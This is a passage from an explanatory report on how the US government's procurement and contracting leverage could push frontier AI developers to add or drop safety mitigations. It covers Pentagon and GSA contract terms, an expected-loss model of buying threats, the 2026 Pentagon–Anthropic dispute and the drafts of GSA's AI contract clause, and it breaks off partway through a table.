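# Government procurement and contracting leverage over frontier AI developers

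## What the US government buys from frontier AI developers, and under which contracts

Governments buy AI models much as companies do, and a big customer can sometimes get a supplier to change what it sells. Procurement leverage is the influence a buyer has because the seller wants the sale. It matters for AI safety because the sellers include frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Can a government use this leverage to make a developer add a mitigation, meaning a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a safeguard, test, access limit or security control? Can it make a developer delay all or part of a model's release until the company meets some condition?

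When the government buys from an AI developer, it has to bargain rather than give orders as a regulator can, and the developer can reject its terms and keep selling to everyone else. The government's leverage therefore depends heavily on contract details, such as how much it has promised to pay and whether it has a contract with the developer at all. The government can also bargain for weaker safety measures. Getting a developer to remove a mitigation is a different power from getting it to add one, and the best-known clash so far, between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic in 2026, was about removal.

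The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" below) buys frontier models mainly through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). For the rest of the government, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices that any federal agency may use. Agencies order on GSA's terms or make their own arrangements. The health department, for instance, gave Anthropic's model Claude to all its workers in December 2025. By October 2026 it was planning to award Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one without competing bids, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

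The Pentagon and GSA use quite different instruments. The Pentagon's CDAO signed other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but binding instrument for research and new technology, exempt from some of the rules that govern ordinary contracts. GSA uses its Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk defines as a long-term, government-wide contract for buying commercial goods and services from pre-approved vendors. GSA settles the terms once and agencies order from the list, but a listing does not commit any agency to buy. Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates government-wide deals directly with technology companies and adds the special prices to the schedule.

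### The Pentagon's awards of 2025

OpenAI won the first Pentagon award in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. CDAO (2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each award, to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little human direction. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement.

A contract's ceiling is the most it may pay, while an obligation is money the government has legally committed. In these awards, the ceiling is a hundred times the obligation. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal spending record for the agreement with that number. By 31 March 2026, more than nine months after signing, amendments had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the agreement's recorded potential value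 by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same initial obligation for Anthropic, as does the Pentagon notice for Google reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the remaining award, also for $1,999,998, under the company name AIQ Phase LLC; by elimination, it is xAI's.

That makes just under $8 million committed at signing, against a headline total of $800 million. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out at the time that the full amount depended on CDAO exercising all its options, which was not guaranteed. Some caution is warranted because only OpenAI's figure is from 2026, the other three date from the summer of 2025, and money for later classified work may be in separate agreements. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for training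 on its AI platform, which was fully obligated from the start, according to HigherGov. That is more than the Pentagon had on record as committed under OpenAI's "$200 million" agreement five months later.

Federal AI contracts commonly have ceilings far above the money committed. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts total obligated federal AI spending at $7.2 billion and the contracts' potential value at $91.8 billion, so about 8% of the potential value was obligated. The four frontier awards began with 1% obligated.

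The Pentagon can get some leverage from the uncommitted $198 million by offering it to a developer that does what it wants. But a developer that refuses loses only the prospect of that money and very little income, at least if it is a company like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with billions of dollars in other sales. The "$200 million contracts" are therefore weak evidence that the government has a strong hold over these companies, because it had not agreed to spend most of that money.

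The Pentagon got more than software for the $2 million it paid each company. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes over 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that reporters obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to brief officials on their models' performance and on where the technology was heading, and to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions. Later amendments added more products, but the government redacted their descriptions.

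Under one item that comes close to a safety duty, all four companies were to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", so that the Pentagon could learn what dangers the next models might bring and mitigate them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies judge the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts so far have rested on thin evidence. Her objection has force, because the value of a forecast depends on the forecaster's candour. The more basic limitation is that nothing in the reported passages obliges a company to add a safeguard or hold back a release, even if it forecasts a risk in full, though the redacted passages could contain such a requirement.

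If anything, the early conditions restricted the government. When OpenAI announced its award, it said every use had to be consistent with its usage policy, the contractual list of things customers may not do with its models. The Pentagon later sought to change this. In 2026 it reached follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified networks, while Anthropic refused to sign without prohibitions on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. Such an arrangement makes a developer harder to replace, regardless of how much money the government has obligated.

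### GSA's deals, from one dollar to pay-per-use

Outside the Pentagon, the sums started even lower. In August 2025, GSA announced that each participating federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 in total. GSA then agreed to the same price for Anthropic's Claude, in a deal open to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google charged 47 cents, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025), and in September GSA agreed to a price of 42 cents for 18 months of xAI's Grok. GSA kept the terms short so that no one model would dominate, according to Fortune (2025).

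By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the deals, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. As the first offers expired that autumn, two of the four developers switched from a nominal price to charging by the token, a small chunk of text used to measure how much a customer uses a model.

| Product | Price in 2025 | GSA's listed terms, 25 November 2026 |
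|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The current terms come from *Buy SI*, GSA's page for agency buyers. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the phrase President Trump ordered departments on 29 September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The products are also the same, and GSA has only partly adopted the new name, since the price list on the same page is still headed "Available AI Solutions and Pricing". Other agencies have been just as uneven, according to Giella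 (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Neither of GSA's new deals with OpenAI and Anthropic requires a minimum purchase. OpenAI's discount runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no platform fee, and its terms include GSA's own AI clause. Anthropic's old price lapsed after a one-month extension, and the replacement also covers state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the expected saving at $1 billion. If that means a saving against list prices, it implies about $1.5 billion in spending on Claude by early 2029, which would be far more than anything the Pentagon had obligated in 2025. However, the saving is Anthropic's own estimate, and no agency has committed to any of the spending.

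Officials and scholars disagree about whether these arrangements have strengthened the government's bargaining position. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, argues that scattered buying wastes the government's bargaining power, since each agency ends up with different terms, and that a single negotiation restores it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the cheap offers used up that power in advance. Workers build their routines around a tool, and leaving it means changing months of habit. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop.

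The renewals show that she was right about price. Agencies that paid a dollar now pay half or more of the list rate for every token, and the bill is hard to forecast. The analyst firm Gartner warns that vendors give customers little insight into how they count tokens, as FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports. Agencies are freer to leave than she feared, at least on paper. With no minimum, an agency can stop paying on the day it stops using the model, without formal termination. But each agency makes that choice for itself, and a developer would probably not notice losing one department, so a threat to stop buying carries weight only if somebody coordinates it.

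The $1 prices also drew a legal challenge. Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells its own AI platform to the government, protested against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in August 2025 and then against Google's. It argued that near-free licences broke commercial pricing rules, shut out competition and would lock agencies in, and that the products fell short of federal security requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears such protests, dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests on 18 December 2025 without ruling on these arguments.

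GAO dismissed the protest over the ChatGPT offer on jurisdictional grounds. GSA had made the offer by changing the price list in an existing schedule contract with Carahsoft, a reseller that had carried the product since June 2024. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO treated the change as contract administration, which it does not review. GAO makes an exception for changes that go beyond the original contract's scope, but only an actual or would-be bidder for that contract may invoke it, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. GAO dismissed the Claude protest on the same grounds. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained of "exploitative loopholes" in a statement to Washington Technology, quoted in *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

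Whether a one-dollar price is lawful therefore remains untested. The decisions do show that GSA can change the terms on which the whole government buys a model by amending one reseller's contract, and that the other companies selling through that reseller have no standing to object at GAO. An official could use the same method to attach safety conditions to a model, if the seller agreed to them.

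### How a model reaches an agency

The government often has no contract with the company that trained the model, which complicates every kind of leverage. Carahsoft's part in the protest illustrates this. The $1 Claude offer was available only on Carahsoft's schedule, so GSA's contract was with Carahsoft, a reseller that Anthropic supplied. Carahsoft also lists products from more than 300 other companies.

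Agencies that build their own tools can also call Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, cloud services that host models on the provider's machines. Agencies can also get a model as part of another company's product. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says that Claude came into wide use at the Pentagon because Anthropic had agreed to integrate it with the systems of Palantir, a data analytics contractor approved for classified work. CDAO said in 2025 that it was also supplying commercial models through Pentagon data platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System, and through an Army workspace that runs on software from Ask Sage, which soon afterward protested against GSA's prices.

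The undisputed facts in the litigation over Anthropic's exclusion show how these layers affect a developer's control over its model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge records that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025, months before it signed an agreement worth "up to $200 million" with Anthropic. It was the partners who accepted Anthropic's usage policy for that work. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the military used the model.

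An agency that buys a model through a contractor can require new mitigations in its agreement with the contractor. The contractor can restrict who logs in or keep its own records of use without the developer's help. But it cannot retrain the model, so it has to get changes to the model itself from the developer, which never signed the agency's terms.

It is also difficult for the government to stop using a model. If the Pentagon had ended only its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude would have remained in Palantir's software and other contractors' products, and the Pentagon would have had to act on those companies too to remove it. Stanton has said that the reseller model served its purpose but causes trouble now that dozens of agencies buy the same products. The 2026 OneGov deals let agencies buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a month after the Claude renewal, GSA was still telling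 buyers on its own page to contact a reseller for both products.

### Security authorisation as the price of entry

Whichever route a model takes, it needs a security authorisation. Cloud services get theirs through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which lets agencies reuse one security review instead of each running its own. Its levels, including Moderate and High, rise with the harm a breach could do. The Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels. Claude received FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, which the district court describes as the highest certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Classified work has further requirements, and the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A developer can avoid some of this process by working through an already approved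 contractor such as Palantir.

Authorisation is the clearest case in these deals of a government customer getting developers to add a mitigation, since security controls count as mitigations. Companies accept the cost and run separate government versions of their products because they cannot make the sale otherwise. But FedRAMP assesses only how well a service protects the government's data, and a model can pass without becoming any less able to help someone plan a cyberattack.

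The FedRAMP authorization requirement is also looser than it sounds, because GSA accepts cloud providers that are still "in the process of obtaining authorization". Anthropic was selling Claude Enterprise at the new discount in October 2026 while its FedRAMP Moderate review was under way, and xAI's 42-cent offer came with an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions. GSA issued its own "authority to use" for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*.

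Authorisation delays the government's own access to AI products. Claude for Government, the FedRAMP High version with Anthropic's coding and agent tools, became generally available on 30 September 2026. Anthropic says it has "near-feature parity" with the commercial products, which private customers could buy without waiting for federal review.

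## How much each side stands to lose if the buying stops

A threat to stop buying should move a frontier developer when refusing would cost it more than giving in. As an inequality, the developer complies when

p(G + S) > C

where p is the chance that the government carries out the threat, G is the government revenue the developer would then lose, S is the private revenue that would go with it, and C is the cost of the mitigation or delay that the government wants. Suppose a developer has $100 million of government sales and $300 million of private sales at risk, and sees a one-in-four chance that officials mean what they say. It should accept any condition that costs less than $100 million and refuse anything dearer.

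The inequality assumes that revenue equals profit, that all amounts cover the same period, that the developer can estimate p, and that complying ends the threat. If the government might punish a company even after it agrees to the terms, p should be the chance of losing the business after refusing minus the chance of losing it after agreeing. Anthropic may have been in that position in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read a later government filing as a concession that the company could not have avoided exclusion simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

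Several things that matter to a developer have no obvious price. Giving in may damage its reputation with some customers and improve it with others, and its staff may object. Government work brings security clearances and access to classified problems, and a company in political favour may get easier treatment from regulators outside procurement. The potential losses can be calculated only by leaving these factors out, but doing so gives the wrong prediction in Anthropic's case.

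### The Pentagon's $200 million against a month's delay

Each Pentagon award has a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $222 million a day, so the ceiling is less than one day's sales. Anthropic has cautioned investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026), but even if its sales fell by half, the ceiling would equal less than two days' revenue.

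The share of revenue was larger when the Pentagon made its threat. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $19 billion in early March 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*. $100 million a year is about half of one per cent of $19 billion.

The other developers are in a similar position. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors, which relies on an audited statement reported by the journalist Ed Zitron. A full year at the Pentagon's ceiling would be 0.8% of that, or less now if OpenAI's revenue has grown since. It would be about 0.03% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which takes in more than $350 billion a year.

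The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or an average of $5.6 billion a month (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Holding back a flagship model for a month would cost much less than that, because customers would keep paying for the older models. The developer would lose the extra sales the new model would have brought in, and perhaps some customers who moved to a rival.

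Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough upper limit for those extra sales. Its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion during October, according to *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet TMTPost. If a delay had kept sales at September's level for one more month, the company would have lost about $830 million. This estimate attributes all of the month's growth to a single release, which is surely too much, but the loss would still exceed $100 million if the release accounted for only an eighth of that growth.

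Anthropic also wouldn't save much money by waiting. EconoTimes reports that it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. Anthropic will owe most of that money whether or not a particular model is on sale, so the revenue lost to a delay is mostly lost profit.

With only G at stake, the Pentagon probably could not get Anthropic to delay a flagship model by a month, even if refusing were certain to lose the company the award. It could get cheaper concessions, such as an extra round of tests or a set of usage logs, either of which might cost a developer only a few million dollars.

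### Private revenue carries most of the threat

Anthropic gave the court much larger figures after 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. It estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the district court.

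Anthropic executives' court declarations give some idea of how that total divides. The company expected more than half a billion dollars of recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, and the public sector accounts for $500 million of it, then S is at least $1.5 billion, or three times G. If the total were $5 billion, S would be nine times G. The split is rough because some public-sector revenue reaches Anthropic through the same contractors that the ban would have driven away.

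The table compares these sums with one month of Anthropic's revenue, at the run rates of $19 billion in March and $81 billion in October. It assumes the developer believes there is a 50% chance that the government will carry out its threat.

| Revenue at stake | Expected loss (p = 0.5) | Share of a month's revenue, March 2026 | Share of a month's revenue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (one year of the Pentagon ceiling) | $50 million | 3% | 0.7% |
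| $500 million (expected public-sector revenue) | $250 million | 16% | 4% |
| $2 billion (a low reading of "multiple billions") | $1 billion | 63% | 15% |

An expected loss of $1 billion is more than the $830 million that a month's delay might cost. The expected loss of Pentagon money alone is about 6% of the cost of the delay. If anything, the threat is larger than the October column shows, because Anthropic made its estimate when it was a quarter of its later size, and its sales to defence contractors may have grown too.

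However, private customers have little reason to leave a developer just because an agency has cancelled a contract. Most of the S in Anthropic's estimate came from the ban on contractors, which went well beyond a decision to stop buying. Anthropic made the same distinction in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which contested the loss of S but conceded the government's right to withhold G. The brief accepted that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and said that the company had never challenged this.

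How much private revenue Anthropic would have lost is in dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, according to the district court, and defence contractors began looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude. One partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Republic World puts the expected revenue lost at more than $100 million. By that estimate, this one civilian project was worth as much to Anthropic as a year of the Pentagon contract at its ceiling.

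The appeals court in Washington was less convinced. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm but found its size "not fully clear". The judges quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in March that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He reasoned that the formal designation, which was narrower than Hegseth's post, covered Claude only where customers used it directly in Pentagon contracts. The judges also cited evidence that the refusal had been good for business, including Amodei's remark to staff that Claude had reached second place in the app store, and S is negative for customers gained this way.

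Anthropic's sales did not collapse. The company was reporting a run rate of $47 billion by May, according to Quartz (2026), and 11,900 customers were each paying it more than $100,000 a year by the end of October, according to TMTPost. These figures are weaker evidence against a large S than they appear, because a court suspended the contractor ban on 26 March. They therefore don't show the effect of a full year under all the restrictions, and sales might have risen faster without the dispute.

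Anthropic could have survived the loss, though losing several billion dollars would have been painful. It had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's share sale.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) lists government "attitudes" towards the company, as well as government actions, among the risks to revenue. Companies have good legal reasons to list every possible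 risk before selling shares, so these warnings are weak evidence of how large the loss would be. They do suggest that Anthropic was still concerned about S eight months after the ban.

Suppliers may be a bigger weak point than customers. Anthropic runs its models largely on other companies' computers. Its commitments include more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business and a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity from xAI, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon and Google also each own at least a tenth of the company. All of these suppliers, including xAI's parent SpaceX, do business with the US military. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped military contractors from selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it, and Anthropic can't sell its models without computers to run them on. The formal designation did not go that far, but a threat of that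 kind puts the whole company at risk, and an estimate based on lost customers would miss most of the potential loss.

### Why Anthropic refused anyway

If only money counted, Anthropic should have given in and dropped its contractual prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Doing so would have required no engineering and cost almost nothing, while refusing risked a loss in the billions.

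Anthropic may have thought p was low. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to exclude the company as a danger to national security. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence requires, on the ground that Anthropic was essential. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and a company facing both threats could reasonably doubt each of them.

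The better explanation is that C included more than money. On 26 February, the day before the deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The company told the district court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities, so a developer that gave in might also have had trouble with its own staff.

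These sums also leave out political favour, another large factor. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline. The government used its export powers, and no purchase was at stake. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth publicly celebrated, and it described the government as an outright adversary of the company. A developer deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon request has to consider what the rest of the government might do to it, which could cost far more than losing any contract.

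A developer that cares only about profit would remove a mitigation under a modest threat, because removing it costs almost nothing and may even save money. Only a very large threat would make it delay a flagship model, since the delay could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer's convictions can reverse this order. A government that wanted more safety could not count on this reversal, because the same convictions would probably have led the company to add the mitigation without being threatened.

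### Companies that cannot do without the government

The government has much more leverage over some of the companies around the developers. In 2024 the US government accounted for roughly three-quarters of sales at Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional defence contractor, and government customers brought in a little over half of Palantir's revenue. If the Pentagon threatened to stop buying from Lockheed Martin, most of the company's sales would be at risk, even without counting S.

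This dependence helps explain where S comes from. If told to choose, Palantir would drop Claude, because it can replace Claude with another model, at some expense, but cannot replace the Pentagon as a customer. The government can therefore put pressure on a developer that barely needs its money by going through contractors that depend on it.

SpaceX is a special case because it owns xAI. The government could in principle threaten its launch and satellite contracts as well as xAI's award, which makes G much larger than $200 million. But p is lower, because the Pentagon and NASA rely on SpaceX's rockets and officials would hesitate to risk their access to orbit over the terms of an AI contract. SpaceX's computing deal with Anthropic is worth $15 billion a year, or 150 times one year's share of the Pentagon's ceiling for Grok. On those figures, SpaceX has more reason to worry about losing Anthropic's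 business than about losing the Pentagon's AI award.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

The size of p depends largely on what the government would lose. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), it was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government's own statements are consistent with its claim. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had been using it in connection with military operations.

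Civilian agencies got rid of Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the President's order, and GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI platform for agencies. The Treasury finished removing Claude by the end of the following week. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The health department began disabling Claude while still asking its staff what depended on it. It later planned a sole-source award to Anthropic, which suggests that it wanted the product back.

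The Pentagon needed longer, and the President's announcement gave departments like it six months, which Hegseth said was for a "seamless transition". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The instruction also required contractors to stop using those products in their Pentagon work.

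Evidence in the court case suggests why the Pentagon and its contractors could not replace Claude immediately. Before any new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate its answers to prompts modelled on real tasks. Replacing Claude with another company's model would presumably require similar work for each system. Contractors had to find out where their products used Claude, or whether they had written those products with it, and then rebuild them. All this came during what the D.C. Circuit called a "significant ongoing military conflict".

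Anthropic had limited power to exploit this dependence because it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. It could have refused to supply updates and new models, which would have hurt the Pentagon more with each month. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The President still threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, which suggests that officials thought they needed its cooperation.

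According to the D.C. Circuit, by 8 April the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The district court's March injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier. It is unclear how much the Pentagon was still using Claude on 1 September.

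Keeping Claude also had drawbacks for the government, and its case rests on them. Hegseth had told Pentagon leaders in January that they needed models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Anthropic had permanently ruled out some of that work, and the two sides had recently disagreed over whether the existing policy covered certain operations. The appeals judges thought it would be a serious imposition to force the military to keep using such a supplier during a conflict, and they weighed this against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". If officials really saw Claude's limits as a danger to operations, then six months of disruption was worth accepting, and p was higher than Claude's usefulness alone would suggest.

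### Other suppliers, and the exception of Mythos

Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". There were many other vendors on the market, but not yet on the classified networks. The Pentagon was already changing that through an amended agreement with OpenAI, dated the same day as the ban.

Buying from several developers strengthens the government's leverage by raising p, because dropping any one supplier does less harm, but weakens it by lowering G, because each supplier gets less of the money. Suppose the Pentagon had offered its whole $800 million to one developer, which saw only a 10% chance of being dropped. Its expected loss would be $80 million. With four developers at $200 million each and a 50% chance of being dropped, each would face an expected loss of $100 million. Splitting the money four ways strengthens this part of the threat only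 if p rises more than fourfold. Adding suppliers doesn't lower S, because private customers don't spend less with a developer when the government also buys from others. Any rise in p therefore proportionally strengthens the part of the threat that depends on S, which is the larger part.

The government's leverage depends as much on what other suppliers will agree to as on how many there are. If it wants a mitigation removed, it needs only one capable rival willing to supply a model without it. One rival is also enough if the government wants a mitigation added, but that rival has to accept an extra burden. If every developer finds the condition too burdensome, four suppliers give the government no more leverage than one, and it must either drop the condition or go without the models.

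Alternatives also lose value when one developer has something the others lack. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model to defend software against cyberattacks. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access and provided substantial free help to national security customers. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the district court, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it.

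NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. The NSA's case is even more striking because the agency is part of the Pentagon, which was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products from all its systems. The government gave the district court no evidence to explain why it wanted to work with a company it called an intolerable risk, though officials might have argued that searching software for flaws requires less trust in a supplier than running military operations. The simplest explanation is that some agencies wanted Mythos more than they wanted to keep up the boycott. Other developers will have noticed, and those with a model that agencies badly want can expect a smaller penalty from a boycott.

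Carrying out a threat may also reduce the number of suppliers in the long run. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups, whose members include many government contractors, wrote that companies had spent weeks working out what a series of social media posts and shifting official statements required of them. The groups warned that if an agency can turn a dispute over contract terms into a finding that a supplier endangers national security, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk. The groups were arguing for one side, however, and the Pentagon easily reached agreements with Anthropic's three main rivals. A small software company with a few federal customers could more easily decide to leave. A frontier developer would instead be tempted to keep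 its government sales small enough that it could afford to lose them, which would reduce G further and leave the government more dependent on threats to private revenue.

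## Contract clauses on testing, model changes, neutrality and refusals

To use its leverage, a government must write contract terms that a developer can follow and an agency can check. Officials rarely write these terms from scratch. Congress can require a term by statute, and the President can order agencies to use one. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memos on how agencies should carry out such orders. Standard clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which most agencies follow, and from each agency's own supplement to it, such as the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). A contracting officer can also negotiate terms for a single contract or order.

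Changing a regulation usually means publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. A class deviation is quicker because it lets an agency's contracting officers depart from the published regulation for a category of purchases. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's contracting officers may use the new wording immediately and must use it from a fixed date, until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. They may also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the company gets something in return.

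Contracts for commercial products usually start from the seller's own terms. Since 1994, federal law has directed agencies to buy such products on terms close to those that private customers get. The reasoning is that a company with a large private market may not sell to the government if it has to rewrite its contracts for one customer. The GSAR term for the seller's standard terms is a "commercial supplier agreement", which normally includes a developer's usage policy. GSA spent about a decade trying to match commercial software terms wherever statute allowed, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. The government therefore has to negotiate for any mitigation that the developer doesn't already offer.

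Two OMB memos supplied many of the terms GSA later tried to negotiate. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. It told agencies to prefer American products, to avoid depending on one vendor, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

OMB's memo M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out a July 2025 order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness on factual questions and ideological neutrality. The memo gave AI contractors duties of transparency, documentation and disclosure, and directed agencies to revise their buying policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). At minimum, agencies had to obtain a usage policy, a model card (the developer's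 summary of how it built and tested the model), guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. OMB did not set a score that a model had to reach.

### GSA's AI clause, from March to October 2026

GSA put these policies into a single contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published a first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a revision on 17 June. It announced the final text on 28 September as a class deviation effective 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. A formal rulemaking is still to follow.

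The March column below comes from the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column relies mainly on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a comparison by three Jenner & Block lawyers, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026). The main accounts for October are Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

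| Subject | March draft | June revision | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI capability bought through the Multiple Award Schedule | Language models that process government data, under any GSA contract | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature |
| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own tests | Right kept, with some disclosure if GSA penalises a contractor for bias | Right kept |
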